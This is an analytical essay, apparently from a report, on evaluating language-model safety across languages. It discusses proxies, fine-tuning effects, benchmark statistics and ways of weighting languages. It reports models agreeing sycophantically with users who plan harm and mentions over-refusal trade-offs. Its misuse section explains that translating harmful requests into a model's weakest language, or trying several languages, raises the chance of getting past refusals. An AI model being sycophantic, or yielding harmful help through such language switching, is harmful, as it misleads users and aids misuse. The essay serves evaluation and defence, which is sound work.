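Fine-tuning in Hindi made Llama less safe in English but safer in Hindi. Fine-tuning a larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, had the opposite effect in several languages. Its failure rate generally fell in English but rose sharply in the language used for fine-tuning, quadrupling in Portuguese. A company that retested this model only in English would have concluded that it had become safer.

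Changes in general ability were a poor predictor of changes in safety, since a model's exam scores could stay the same or improve while its failure rate changed a lot. In the two models in the table, failure rates in the fine-tuning language tended to rise more when that language was well-resourced than when it had little text. Translation quality may have contributed to this, because native speakers judged 17 percent of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in the other languages.

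Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the 3-to-4-billion-parameter models less than the smallest ones, and much larger models may change even less. But a failure rate measured before fine-tuning is poor evidence about the model afterwards, even in the same language. Predicting how a fine-tuned model will behave in an untested language therefore involves two uncertain steps, from the original model to the fine-tuned one and from tested languages to the untested one.

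### What one counterexample refutes

One language with a real breakdown refutes the claim that a model is safe in every language, however many other languages it passes in. If Ivanova's Tajik result holds up even at 60 percent instead of 92, nobody can claim that Qwen2.5-14B refuses reliably in all languages.

A claim about a model's average failure rate can still be true if the model fails far more often in one language. Suppose a developer estimates that the rate averages 3 percent over 200 languages, but one of them turns out to have a rate of 92 percent instead of 3. The average rises by 89/200, or about 0.4 points, to 3.4 percent, so a claim that it is below 5 percent is still true. A 95 percent prediction interval also allows for some exceptions.

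The same reasoning applies within a stratum. Bashkir and Tajik are two of the 222 languages in class 1 of the six-class scheme. Their failure rates show that the model is not safe in every class 1 language. But if the other 220 had an average failure rate of 2 percent, the class average would still be only 2.8 percent. Two languages are too few to rule this out, although few people would expect the other 220 to do so well after seeing these results.

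More counterexamples make a claim about a stratum harder to defend, especially if the testers chose the languages at random. In the test by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen and Llama both failed to refuse more than half of the harmful prompts in each of the six low-resource languages. If they did so in only half of all low-resource languages, a random draw of six would give this result about once in 64 tries. Aziz and colleagues didn't choose their languages at random, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the problem affects many low-resource languages for these two models, at least as measured by refusals.

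A counterexample is also specific to a model. Qwen failed to refuse 77 percent of the harmful Swahili prompts and Gemma only 14 percent, so "safety breaks down in Swahili" is true of Qwen but misleading about Gemma. Using the Qwen result against a claim about Gemma, or about a newer Qwen model, requires extrapolating between models as well as languages.

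## Predicting safety from capability and tokenizer measures

Testers know that Qwen is much less safe than Gemma in Swahili only because someone tested both models in Swahili. Nobody will run these tests for most languages, so testers may have to rely on a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the model's exam scores or the number of tokens its tokenizer uses per word.

A proxy is useful only if it predicts the failure rate in languages that nobody used to fit it. Checking this takes four steps:

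1. Measure the proxy and the failure rate in some languages.
2. Fit a formula that converts the proxy into a failure rate.
3. Apply the formula to languages left out of step 2.
4. Compare the predictions with the measured rates, and with a simple guess such as the average of the fitted languages.

Many studies stop after step 2 and report how much of the variation the formula explains. This measures fit rather than prediction, and a formula with enough variables can fit any set of numbers.

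### Tokenizer fertility

Fertility is the number of tokens divided by the number of words. The table shows two invented ways to split the same sentence.

| Tokenizer | "The weather is nice today" | Tokens | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | The · weather · is · nice · today | 5 | 1.0 |
| Inefficient | Th · e · we · ath · er · i · s · ni · ce · to · d · ay | 12 | 2.4 |

Developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, so users can't lower its fertility later. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites a finding that the same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

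Fertility is usually low in languages with a lot of training text, because tokenizers learn to treat frequent character sequences as single tokens. But it can be high for other reasons. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer for English and Nepali that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Its developers twice added more Nepali text, but the figure didn't change. The cause was a rule that split words at every character that isn't a letter. Nepali marks most vowels with signs that don't count as letters, so the rule cut the word नेपाली ("Nepali") into six pieces, and the tokenizer could not rejoin them.

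Fertility per word also makes little sense for languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese. For this reason, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses tokens per character instead.

### Similarity to English

Representational similarity to English measures whether a model organizes meanings in another language as it does in English. A common version is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same sentences through the model in both languages and average the activations over each sentence. In each language, they then calculate how similar every sentence is to every other one, and they compare the two tables of similarities, K and L:

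CKA = Σ(K × L) ÷ √(ΣK² × ΣL²)

The researchers first center both tables around zero, then take the sums over all pairs of sentences. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

This kind of measure may track safety, since Li and colleagues found that training against toxic text carried over better to languages in which the model could match sentences with their English translations. But Aziz and colleagues found models that internally distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones and still answered the harmful ones.

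CKA also requires translated sentences. Researchers often use FLORES-200, which has professional translations into 200 languages but leaves out most of the world's languages.

### What predicts capability

*DEPART* is the most thorough study of such predictors. Its main analysis covers seven open models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages. The study measures capability through tasks such as exam questions and mathematics problems, and includes no safety test.

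The researchers first estimated how much scores vary between languages once differences between models and benchmarks are taken out. On tasks that test understanding, the spread was 7.8 points. They then added each language's resource class, script, family and distance from English in grammar, sound and geography, and the unexplained spread fell to 3.5 points. The share of variance that these features explain is

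explained share = 1 − (remaining spread ÷ original spread)²

These rounded figures give about 80 percent. The published estimates are 79 percent for understanding (90 percent interval 57 to 93) and 92 percent for reasoning (90 percent interval 73 to 99).

The researchers added fertility and similarity to English in a later step, so those percentages don't include them. Similarity to English was then the strongest single predictor. An increase of one standard deviation went with 6.5 more points on understanding and 9.4 more on reasoning. Fertility had no clear effect on average, but its effect on reasoning varied between models by about 6 points in either direction, so a formula that uses fertility needs a separate fit for each model.

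*IndicDBBench* (2026) found a clearer link in a test where models wrote database queries from questions in Indian languages. Across 24 pairs of model and language, higher fertility correlated with a larger drop in accuracy from English (0.59). But the pairs cover only four models and six language varieties, one of them a mix of Hindi and English. The researchers treat fertility as one contributing factor, not a sufficient explanation.

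*DEPART* also includes something close to a prediction test. The researchers held out one language at a time from a benchmark and predicted the seven models' scores in that language. The predictions were off by an average of 4.0 points for understanding and 6.9 for reasoning. For reasoning, the error was about 10 points in the two lowest resource classes and 5 in the two above them.

This test is easier than predicting a language nobody has tested. The hidden language still appeared in data from other benchmarks, so the formula could learn how well the models handled it. The test also included no languages from class 0, which contains most of the world's languages. The researchers didn't compare their predictions with a simple guess.

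### Sycophancy in 38 languages

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied similar predictors to a behavior more closely related to safety, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan to do harm. The researchers gave six open models 4,950 prompts in each of 38 languages, on topics from diets to illegal activities. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

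For each prompt, the researchers prepared one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses. They calculated the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each answer, rather than having it write its own. They counted the model as sycophantic on that prompt if the agreeing answer scored higher. The table shows the percentage of prompts where this happened.

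| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 lowest-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Sarvam-M, which its developers built for Indian languages, has the lowest rates in the first two tiers and nearly the highest in the third.

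These rates are hard to interpret as safety failures, because a model that couldn't distinguish the two answers would score about 50 percent. In the lowest tier, four of the six models score within 8 points of that, possibly because their comprehension was too poor to favor either answer.

The results by topic fit this explanation. If safety training specifically had failed, the gap between the highest and lowest tiers should be larger on safety-critical topics than on neutral ones. Qwen's gap was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. The two gaps differed most for Sarvam-M, at 40.9 and 34.6 points.

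Several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70 percent of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which incomprehension alone can't explain. But in the published examples, the agreeing answers repeat more of the user's words, and a model that barely knows a language might assign repeated words a higher probability without agreeing with the user.

### A close fit with many categories

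Shah and colleagues found that resource tier alone explained 32 to 72 percent of the variation in sycophancy between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to between 61 and 90 percent, and they conclude that structural properties of a language affect sycophancy.

That conclusion is weak because the regression has too many categories for 38 languages. The languages use 18 scripts, and 13 of those are each used by only one language. If the regression includes a separate effect for such a script, it fits that language exactly, whatever the language's rate is. With the tiers, families and scripts that the researchers list, the regression would fit 22 of the 38 languages exactly.

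It is possible to calculate how well meaningless categories would do. Family and script add 23 parameters to a formula that had 35 languages' worth of information left over after fitting the tiers. On average, 23 random variables would explain 23/35 of the remaining variance:

expected fit = tier fit + (1 − tier fit) × 23/35

| Model | Tier alone (%) | With family and script (%) | Expected with 23 random variables (%) |
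|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 61.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 33.3 | 64.6 | 77.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.2 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.9 | 74.5 | 82.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 71.6 | 90.5 | 90.3 |

For five of the models, family and script did worse than random variables would be expected to do. The researchers may have merged some categories before fitting, which would lower the values in the last column. Unless they merged many, the improvement is not evidence that family or script matters.

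*DEPART* had the same problem in a side analysis of text generation in 12 languages, where nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language. It treated the explained share there as uninterpretable and left the analysis out of its main results.

### Whether fertility causes the failures

Shah and colleagues go further and claim causal evidence for the role of the tokenizer. Their charts show sycophancy rising with fertility in the general-purpose models. They argue that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M do well in Indian languages but badly in Khmer and Lao because their tokenizers split the Indian languages efficiently but not Khmer or Lao.

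But the developers of these two models also trained them on more text in the languages they targeted, as the researchers say. More training text could lower both fertility and sycophancy without one causing the other. The charts also show no clear link between fertility and sycophancy in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. If higher fertility caused more sycophancy, languages with higher fertility in these models should also have higher sycophancy.

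The lowest tier, which consists of Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, makes the causes even harder to separate. All five have little text, and four of them each have a script that no other language in the set uses. The researchers also counted tokens per space-delimited word, which overstates fertility in Burmese, Khmer and Lao because these languages don't use spaces between words.

Other evidence also suggests that fertility and training data overlap but are not the same. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares the activation direction that represents a model's assistant persona across 30 languages. The higher a language's fertility, the less its direction resembled the English one (a correlation of −0.875). But a language's share of web text still predicted the resemblance after the researchers controlled for fertility.

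A better experiment would isolate the effect of the faulty rule in the Nepali tokenizer. Researchers could train two models on the same text, one whose tokenizer has the rule and one whose tokenizer doesn't, give both the same safety training and compare their failure rates in Nepali. Any consistent difference would come from the tokenizer.

### The tokenizer check in *IndicSafe*

*IndicSafe* tested ten models on the same 500 prompts in 12 Indic languages and found that the safety labels often changed with the language. To check whether the models were unable to read some scripts, the study ran 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenizers and looked for unknown tokens, which stand for text that a tokenizer can't represent. It found none in any of the 12 languages.

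The result is weak evidence about the ten tested models, because the two tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, which were not among them. Many current tokenizers also never produce unknown tokens, since they can break any text into bytes, but they can still split text into far more pieces in one language than in another. The two tokenizers produced only 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word, but the ten models' own tokenizers could produce many more.

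The widely quoted figure of 12.8 percent agreement also makes the differences in safety look larger than they are. A prompt counts as consistent only if all 12 translations get the same label (safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous). A safe answer in Hindi and a refusal in Tamil therefore count as disagreement, although neither is harmful. If each translation independently had an 84 percent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12 percent of the time (0.84^12). Some of the mismatches could also come from errors by the judge, whose chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.64.

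### Exam accuracy and unsafe answers

Exam accuracy is a more direct measure of whether a model understands a language. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models on translations of HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, and compared the models' rates of unsafe answers with their scores on a general knowledge exam in eight languages. Across all pairs of model and language, higher exam accuracy went with fewer unsafe answers (a rank correlation of −0.70).

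Some of this correlation comes from differences between models, since a model that is better overall may have both higher accuracy and a lower failure rate in every language. To predict an untested language, testers need the relationship to hold within one model. The published figures allow a separate calculation for each:

| Model | Rank correlation over eight languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.98 |
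| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o | −0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.31 |

The relationship is strong in five of the six models. In Sonnet 4 it has the opposite sign, but all of the model's failure rates were between 1.5 and 6 percent, so chance could easily have changed their order.

A correlation over all eight languages still measures fit rather than prediction. To test prediction, one can fit a straight line for each model to the six better-resourced languages (English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic and Korean) and use it to predict the other two. The table gives the results in percent, with negative predictions set to zero.

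| Model | Bengali, predicted | Bengali, measured | Swahili, predicted | Swahili, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 | 44.5 | 27.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.1 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 54.0 | 34.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.6 | 38.0 | 23.2 | 33.0 |

The predictions are off by 10.6 points on average. Using each model's average over the six languages as the prediction gives an error of 16.1 points, so using exam accuracy reduces the error by about a third. But 10 of the 12 predictions from exam accuracy are too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety claim. Two languages are also far too few to establish how large the error usually is.

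The proxy is also unavailable in some languages. Atil and colleagues measured safety in Turkish and Telugu, but the exam had no version in either language. In Telugu, four of the six models failed on more than a third of the requests.

### Beyond the measured range

Interpolation means predicting safety in a language whose proxy value lies within the range of the fitted languages. Extrapolation means predicting outside that range, and it relies on the untested assumption that the relationship between the proxy and safety keeps the same shape there. Testers who fit a proxy on well-resourced languages and apply it to poorly resourced ones are nearly always extrapolating.

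Such predictions can be badly wrong, as they are for Qwen2.5-14B. Atil and colleagues also tested this model on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. A line fitted to the six better-resourced languages gives the predictions for Bengali and Swahili.

| Language | Exam accuracy (%) | Predicted failure rate (%) | Measured failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six better-resourced languages | 65 to 79 | – | 0.0 to 0.6 |
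| Bengali | 54 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Swahili | 39 | 1.1 | 44.8 |

The line is nearly flat because the model hardly ever failed in the six languages. The model did slightly worse than predicted in Bengali and about 40 times worse in Swahili. It may need some minimum understanding of a language before its safety training works there, and its understanding of all six languages is well above that minimum.

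Adding Bengali to the fit raises the prediction for Swahili only to 2.2 percent. If there is a threshold, it lies between 54 and 39 percent accuracy, and only results from languages in or below that range can show where. A more flexible curve has the same problem, because many curves would fit the seven languages equally well but give very different predictions for Swahili.

The Swahili figure is less certain than the others because no Swahili speaker checked the judge's labels. But the judge would have to be wrong about nearly all the answers it labeled unsafe for the true rate to be as low as 1.1 percent.

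### When better understanding means more failures

A model needs some ability in a language to give harmful help in it. As its understanding improves from almost nothing, its failure rate may rise, then fall once it can also recognize harmful requests. A measure of understanding would then correlate positively with failure rate in the first range and negatively in the second.

On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 44.5 percent of the Bengali requests but only 17.0 percent of the Swahili ones, although its exam accuracy was lower in Swahili (35 percent, against 45 percent in Bengali). Atil and colleagues counted invalid answers separately from unsafe ones, so a model that often misunderstands requests gets a lower failure rate. This may explain the low Swahili figure. On AdvBench, though, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 36.2 percent of the Swahili requests, so the effect also depends on the prompts.

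*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini refused 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, and that low rates of harmful answers in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. It recommends publishing comprehension rates next to failure rates. Aya 101 understood Yoruba poorly even though it was trained on the language, so including a language in training data doesn't guarantee comprehension. Better comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and gave few harmful answers in all three.

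The direction of the safety gap between English and other languages can also differ between model families. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were generally safer. A formula fitted to GPT models could therefore wrongly predict that Grok fails more often in Bengali than in English.

Higher capability in a language can also go with more safety on one type of prompt and less on another. Atil and colleagues found that English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for a jailbreak that rewrites requests as logical formulas. They suggest that models are easier to trick this way in English because they understand such formulas better in it. A proxy fitted on plain requests could therefore rank languages in the wrong order for this kind of attack.

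### Validating a proxy

The slope and even the sign of the relationship between a proxy and safety vary, so testers need to validate the proxy for the model and type of prompt they care about. To measure fertility, they should use that model's own tokenizer and, in languages written without spaces between words, count tokens per character or per translated sentence.

Testers should also leave out a whole stratum of languages, as in the Apertus example, rather than just one language. If the proxy is meant for languages with little text, they should fit it without the lowest tier and then predict that tier, which requires safety results from several languages in it. Zhang and colleagues found that answers in low-resource languages vary more from one run to the next, so testers need repeated runs there. Otherwise, noise in the safety test could make the proxy look more or less accurate than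 it is.

Testers should judge a proxy by its error in predicting the failure rate, which Zhang and colleagues did not report for left-out languages. For a limit such as "no more than 5 percent", testers should also count the languages with a predicted rate below the limit and a measured rate above it. In the AdvBench example, both predicted rates were below 5 percent but the measured rate in Swahili was 44.8 percent, so the count is one out of two.

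## Claims about the weakest language and claims weighted by speakers

A limit such as "no more than 5 percent" can apply to the average user, the average language or every language. A model can meet one version of the limit and badly miss another, so a safety claim has to specify which version it uses. The choice depends on who could be harmed and how.

### Four summaries of the same results

Suppose a developer tests a model in three languages:

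| Language | Speakers (millions) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 60 |

There are at least four ways to summarize these results:

- The speaker-weighted mean counts each language by its number of speakers. Here it is (1,500 × 1 + 80 × 5 + 10 × 60) / 1,590, or 1.6 percent.
- The unweighted mean counts each language once, which gives (1 + 5 + 60) / 3, or 22 percent.
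- The worst value is the failure rate in the weakest language, 60 percent.
- The mean of the worst tenth is the average over the tenth of the languages with the highest failure rates. With only three languages, it is the same as the worst value.

The mean of the worst tenth is more useful for a longer list of languages. Suppose two models each cover 200 languages. The first fails on 60 percent of prompts in one language and the second does so in 20 languages, while both fail on 2 percent in every other language. The worst value is 60 percent for both models, but the mean of the worst tenth is 4.9 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. This mean distinguishes a failure in one language from failures in many, though speakers of the one failing language would learn little from the 4.9 percent.

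According to *DEPART*, most multilingual benchmarks publish a score for each language together with an unweighted mean.

### Counting speakers or counting languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, propose a formula that covers both kinds of mean and everything in between. It gives each language a weight based on its number of speakers, n, and an exponent, τ (tau):

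weight of a language = n^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

global score = sum over all languages of (weight × utility)

Utility is the system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance. With τ = 1, the formula counts speakers, and with τ = 0, it counts languages. The same weights work for failure rates. For the three languages above, they give:

| τ | Weight of language C (%) | Overall failure rate (%) |
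|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 22.0 |

With τ = 0.5, a language with 100 times as many speakers counts ten times as much. It is hard to say why ten would be the right number, but if a developer publishes the result for several values of τ, readers can at least see how much the result depends on τ.

The exponent also changes which languages a developer should improve first. Blasi and colleagues found that the priorities were Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish when they weighted languages by number of speakers, and languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, when they weighted all languages equally. A balance between the two put languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba first. Machine translation from English scored 0.25 when weighted by speakers but about 0.005 when all languages counted equally, because published results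 covered 101 languages.

The simplest way to treat an untested language is to assume a utility of zero, which Blasi and colleagues call naive but often reasonable. This assumption is cautious for translation. Failure rates have no equally simple default, since they can be lower when the model's comprehension of a language is minimal than when it is moderate.

### Measuring inequality between languages

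Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, combine the speaker-weighted score with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every language has the same score and approaches 1 if a single language has all the performance:

Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs of languages) ÷ (2 × number of languages² × mean score)

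The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark that tracks language technology worldwide, also uses both measures.

The Gini coefficient measures only relative differences. If a developer cut the failure rates in the example from 1, 5 and 60 percent to 0.1, 0.5 and 6 percent, the coefficient would stay at 0.60, even though the model would fail a tenth as often in every language. *DEPART* reports two models that had nearly the same Gini coefficient on tests of language understanding (0.110 and 0.108) but mean scores of 0.354 and 0.591.

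When applied to safety, the Gini coefficient also depends on whether testers count failures or safe answers. Failure rates of 1, 5 and 60 percent give a coefficient of 0.60, while the corresponding shares of safe answers, 99, 95 and 40 percent, give 0.17. A developer could publish either number for the same model.

One remedy, which *DEPART* takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is to multiply the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. For the shares of safe answers, this gives 65 for the original model and 96 for the improved one, so it does reflect the improvement.

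Untested languages can also dominate the Gini coefficient. Khanuja and colleagues calculated it over 23 languages, English and the 22 with official status in India, but test data for judging whether one sentence follows from another existed in only three of them. Accuracy on this task ranged from 74.1 to 78.7 percent across three models, while the coefficient was 0.88 for every model. They conclude that none of the models had reduced the disparity between languages. But if the 20 languages without data count as zero, the coefficient is 20/23, or 0.87, even for a model that does equally well in the three tested languages, so the 0.88 mostly reflects how many languages had test data.

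### Choosing a model by its weakest language

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, ask how to choose between two models when one does better in ten languages, the other does better in three, and they tie in two. They found that researchers usually picked the model with the higher unweighted mean without justifying the choice. They propose a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are fair only if they benefit the worst off. Under this max-min rule, the better model is the one with the higher score in its own weakest language. If two models tie, the rule compares their scores in their second-weakest languages.

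The mean and the max-min rule can rank models differently. On one question-answering test, the model XLM-R had a higher mean score than the model MMTE, 65.1 against 58.1. But XLM-R scored 31.9 in its weakest language, while MMTE never scored below 49.9, so MMTE ranks higher under the max-min rule.

The max-min rule can also be justified without appealing to fairness. Suppose a developer doesn't know how much each language will matter after launch. A weighted mean of the failure rates can't exceed the worst rate, and it equals that rate if all the weight falls on the weakest language. The worst rate is therefore the lowest upper limit the developer can guarantee for any weights. Choudhury and Deshpande allow developers to rule out implausible weights. If a developer knows that language C will have at most 2 percent of the users and B at most 10 percent, the weighted rate is at most 0.02 ×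 60 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.88 × 1, or 2.6 percent.

Used alone, the rule can lead to choosing a model that gives far more unsafe answers overall. A second model with failure rates of 10, 10 and 12 percent would rank above the one in the example, because its highest rate is 12 percent rather than 60. But if each speaker sent one harmful prompt, the second model would give 159 million unsafe answers and the first would give 25 million.

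The worst value also depends on a single test, which may be faulty. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and leaving out those with unreliable tests.

### Ordinary users and exposure

The case for weighting by speakers has three premises:

1. Ordinary users write in a language that suits them and don't switch languages to get around a refusal.
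2. The harm to them grows with the number of unsafe answers they receive.
3. That number is the number of risky requests in each language times the failure rate there.

If all three hold, the weighted mean tracks the total harm to users. In the example, halving the failure rate in language A would prevent 7.5 million unsafe answers, while eliminating all failures in language C would prevent only 6 million.

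The same weighting can almost completely hide failures in a language with few speakers. Bodo, an official language in India, has 1.6 million speakers and makes up about 0.1 percent of the speaker counts that Khanuja and colleagues use. If a model went from never failing in Bodo to failing on every prompt, the weighted mean failure rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Speaker counts are also a poor measure of exposure. Many people speak two or three of the 23 languages, so the counts add up to about 1.57 billion, although India's 2011 census counted only 1.21 billion people. Users switch languages too. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95 percent of the Italian chatbot users surveyed wrote in Italian, and 52 percent also used English.

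Developers could weight languages by actual use instead, but the figures vary widely between sources. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compares the languages in a sample of 600 conversations from a public chatbot log with estimates of the languages internet users speak. English accounted for 76.3 percent of the conversations but 25.9 percent of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8 percent of the conversations and 19.4 percent of internet users. A failure rate of 10 percent in Chinese would add 0.2 percentage points to an average weighted by the log and 1.9 to one weighted by internet users. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of about 143,000 conversations that users had shared online, is 61.8 percent English and 18.0 percent Japanese, with every other language below 3 percent.

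How often people use a language with a model also depends on how well the model handles it. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 2024 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from about 55,000 regular users. People used Arabic less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages hardly appeared. In Asia and Africa, users wrote in English more often than its share of speakers would suggest, especially where models handled the local languages badly. The study sampled up to 250 users per country, so it doesn't represent overall use, and models have improved since. But it suggests that weighting by use is circular. If a model works badly in a language, few people use it in that language, so the language gets little weight in the average meant to reveal such problems.

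The right weights may also differ by type of harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected complete chat histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, 88.6 percent of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to do a task, such as writing code, were in English, compared with 68.7 percent of those in which people expressed feelings or reflected on their lives. Most of this difference came from the topics people discussed. If a model failed on 2 percent of prompts in English and 12 percent in other languages, its weighted failure rate in India would be 3.1 percent with the weights for tasks and 5.1 percent with those for personal conversations. A test of answers about self-harm should probably use weights closer to the second set. The exact shares are uncertain because the participants were online gig workers and the software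 that identified languages often misidentifies romanized Hindi.

### Deliberate misuse

Someone who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into any language, including one they don't speak, and translate the answer back. If they know which language the model fails in most often, the failure rate in that language is a better guide to their chance of success than any average across languages.

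A misuser needs a usable answer, not just a model that doesn't refuse. The weakest language for misuse is therefore one in which the model rarely refuses and writes well enough to help. The comprehension rates that *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* recommends publishing can help testers rule out languages that the model doesn't understand.

A claim about the weakest language depends on which languages the model can use, and that set grows as models improve. Suppose a model can use 50 languages and fails on at most 3 percent of the prompts in each. Its successor can use 80 and fails on 20 percent of the prompts in one of the new languages. The claim "no more than 3 percent in any usable language" is then false of the successor, even if the successor is safer in all 50 original languages.

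The failure rate in the weakest language can also understate the danger, because a misuser can try several languages. If a model fails on 5 percent of prompts in each of ten languages, and does so independently, the chance that it fails on a given prompt in at least one language is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The true figure would be lower because failures are rarely independent, and a prompt that causes a failure in one language is more likely to cause one in another.

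Switching languages is only one way around a model's safeguards. In the government institutes' joint test, Vij and colleagues found that protection was weakest against jailbreaks. Someone who can jailbreak a model in English doesn't need to switch to a language with weaker safeguards. The case for focusing on the weakest language is most convincing for harms that a few successful answers could cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. For harms that mostly affect users, the number of people exposed matters more.

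### Small language communities

People who speak a small language have as strong a claim to protection as anyone else, and better safety in English does not compensate them for failures in their own language. This supports a safety floor, meaning a maximum failure rate for every language regardless of how many people speak it. Choudhury and Deshpande find a similar idea in many criticisms of multilingual models, namely that every language has a right to technology however few speakers or resources it has.

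*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives two examples from social media of what can happen without such protection. An assessment that Facebook commissioned found that the company had not done enough before 2018 to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International found that the company's moderation had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. These cases concern users' posts rather than chatbot answers, and language was not the only cause. The paper also cites Deng and colleagues, who found that even when users had no harmful intent, language models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little text as in those with plenty.

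An improving average does not guarantee any improvement for the worst-off languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested models that screen text for harm in eleven languages, on how well they ranked veiled hate speech above harmless text that resembles hate speech. From the table of results, one can calculate how much a larger version of the same model helped, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect:

| Model | Mean of eleven languages | Arabic | Romanized Hindi |
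|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The larger model scored much better on average but no better in romanized Hindi. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so the scores are weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. But Arabic and Hindi have hundreds of millions of speakers, so languages that need a minimum standard can be widely spoken.

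The smaller model wrongly flagged only 22.7 percent of the harmless texts in romanized Hindi, the lowest figure for any of the languages, but it also missed 72.1 percent of the veiled hate speech, the highest figure. The rate of wrongly flagged texts alone would have suggested that the model treated romanized Hindi best. A minimum standard for chatbots likewise needs to limit both over-refusal and failures.

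A developer could still meet both limits by blocking a language altogether, leaving its speakers with no service. But a floor avoids the bad trade that the max-min rule can require, because once every language meets the floor, the developer is free to reduce the speaker-weighted mean. The level of the floor is hard to choose, and the Frontier Model Forum's proposal for a minimum safety floor does not specify one.

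### A different sample for each claim

The best way to divide a test among languages depends on which summary the claim uses. The table shows roughly how to divide 1,000 prompts among the three languages in the example, and the result if the tester left out language C. The divisions in the first two rows minimize the margin of error. The third uses 30 prompts per language to find the weakest one and the rest to test that language further.

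| Summary | Prompts in A | Prompts in B | Prompts in C | Result without C (%) | True value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-weighted mean | 870 | 100 | 30 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Unweighted mean | 120 | 270 | 610 | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| Worst value | 30 | 30 | 940 | 5.0 | 60.0 |

As with Neyman allocation, the tester needs a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand. A test designed to estimate the speaker-weighted mean is a poor basis for a claim about the weakest language. For example, with only 30 prompts, the 60 percent failure rate in language C has a margin of error of about 18 points.

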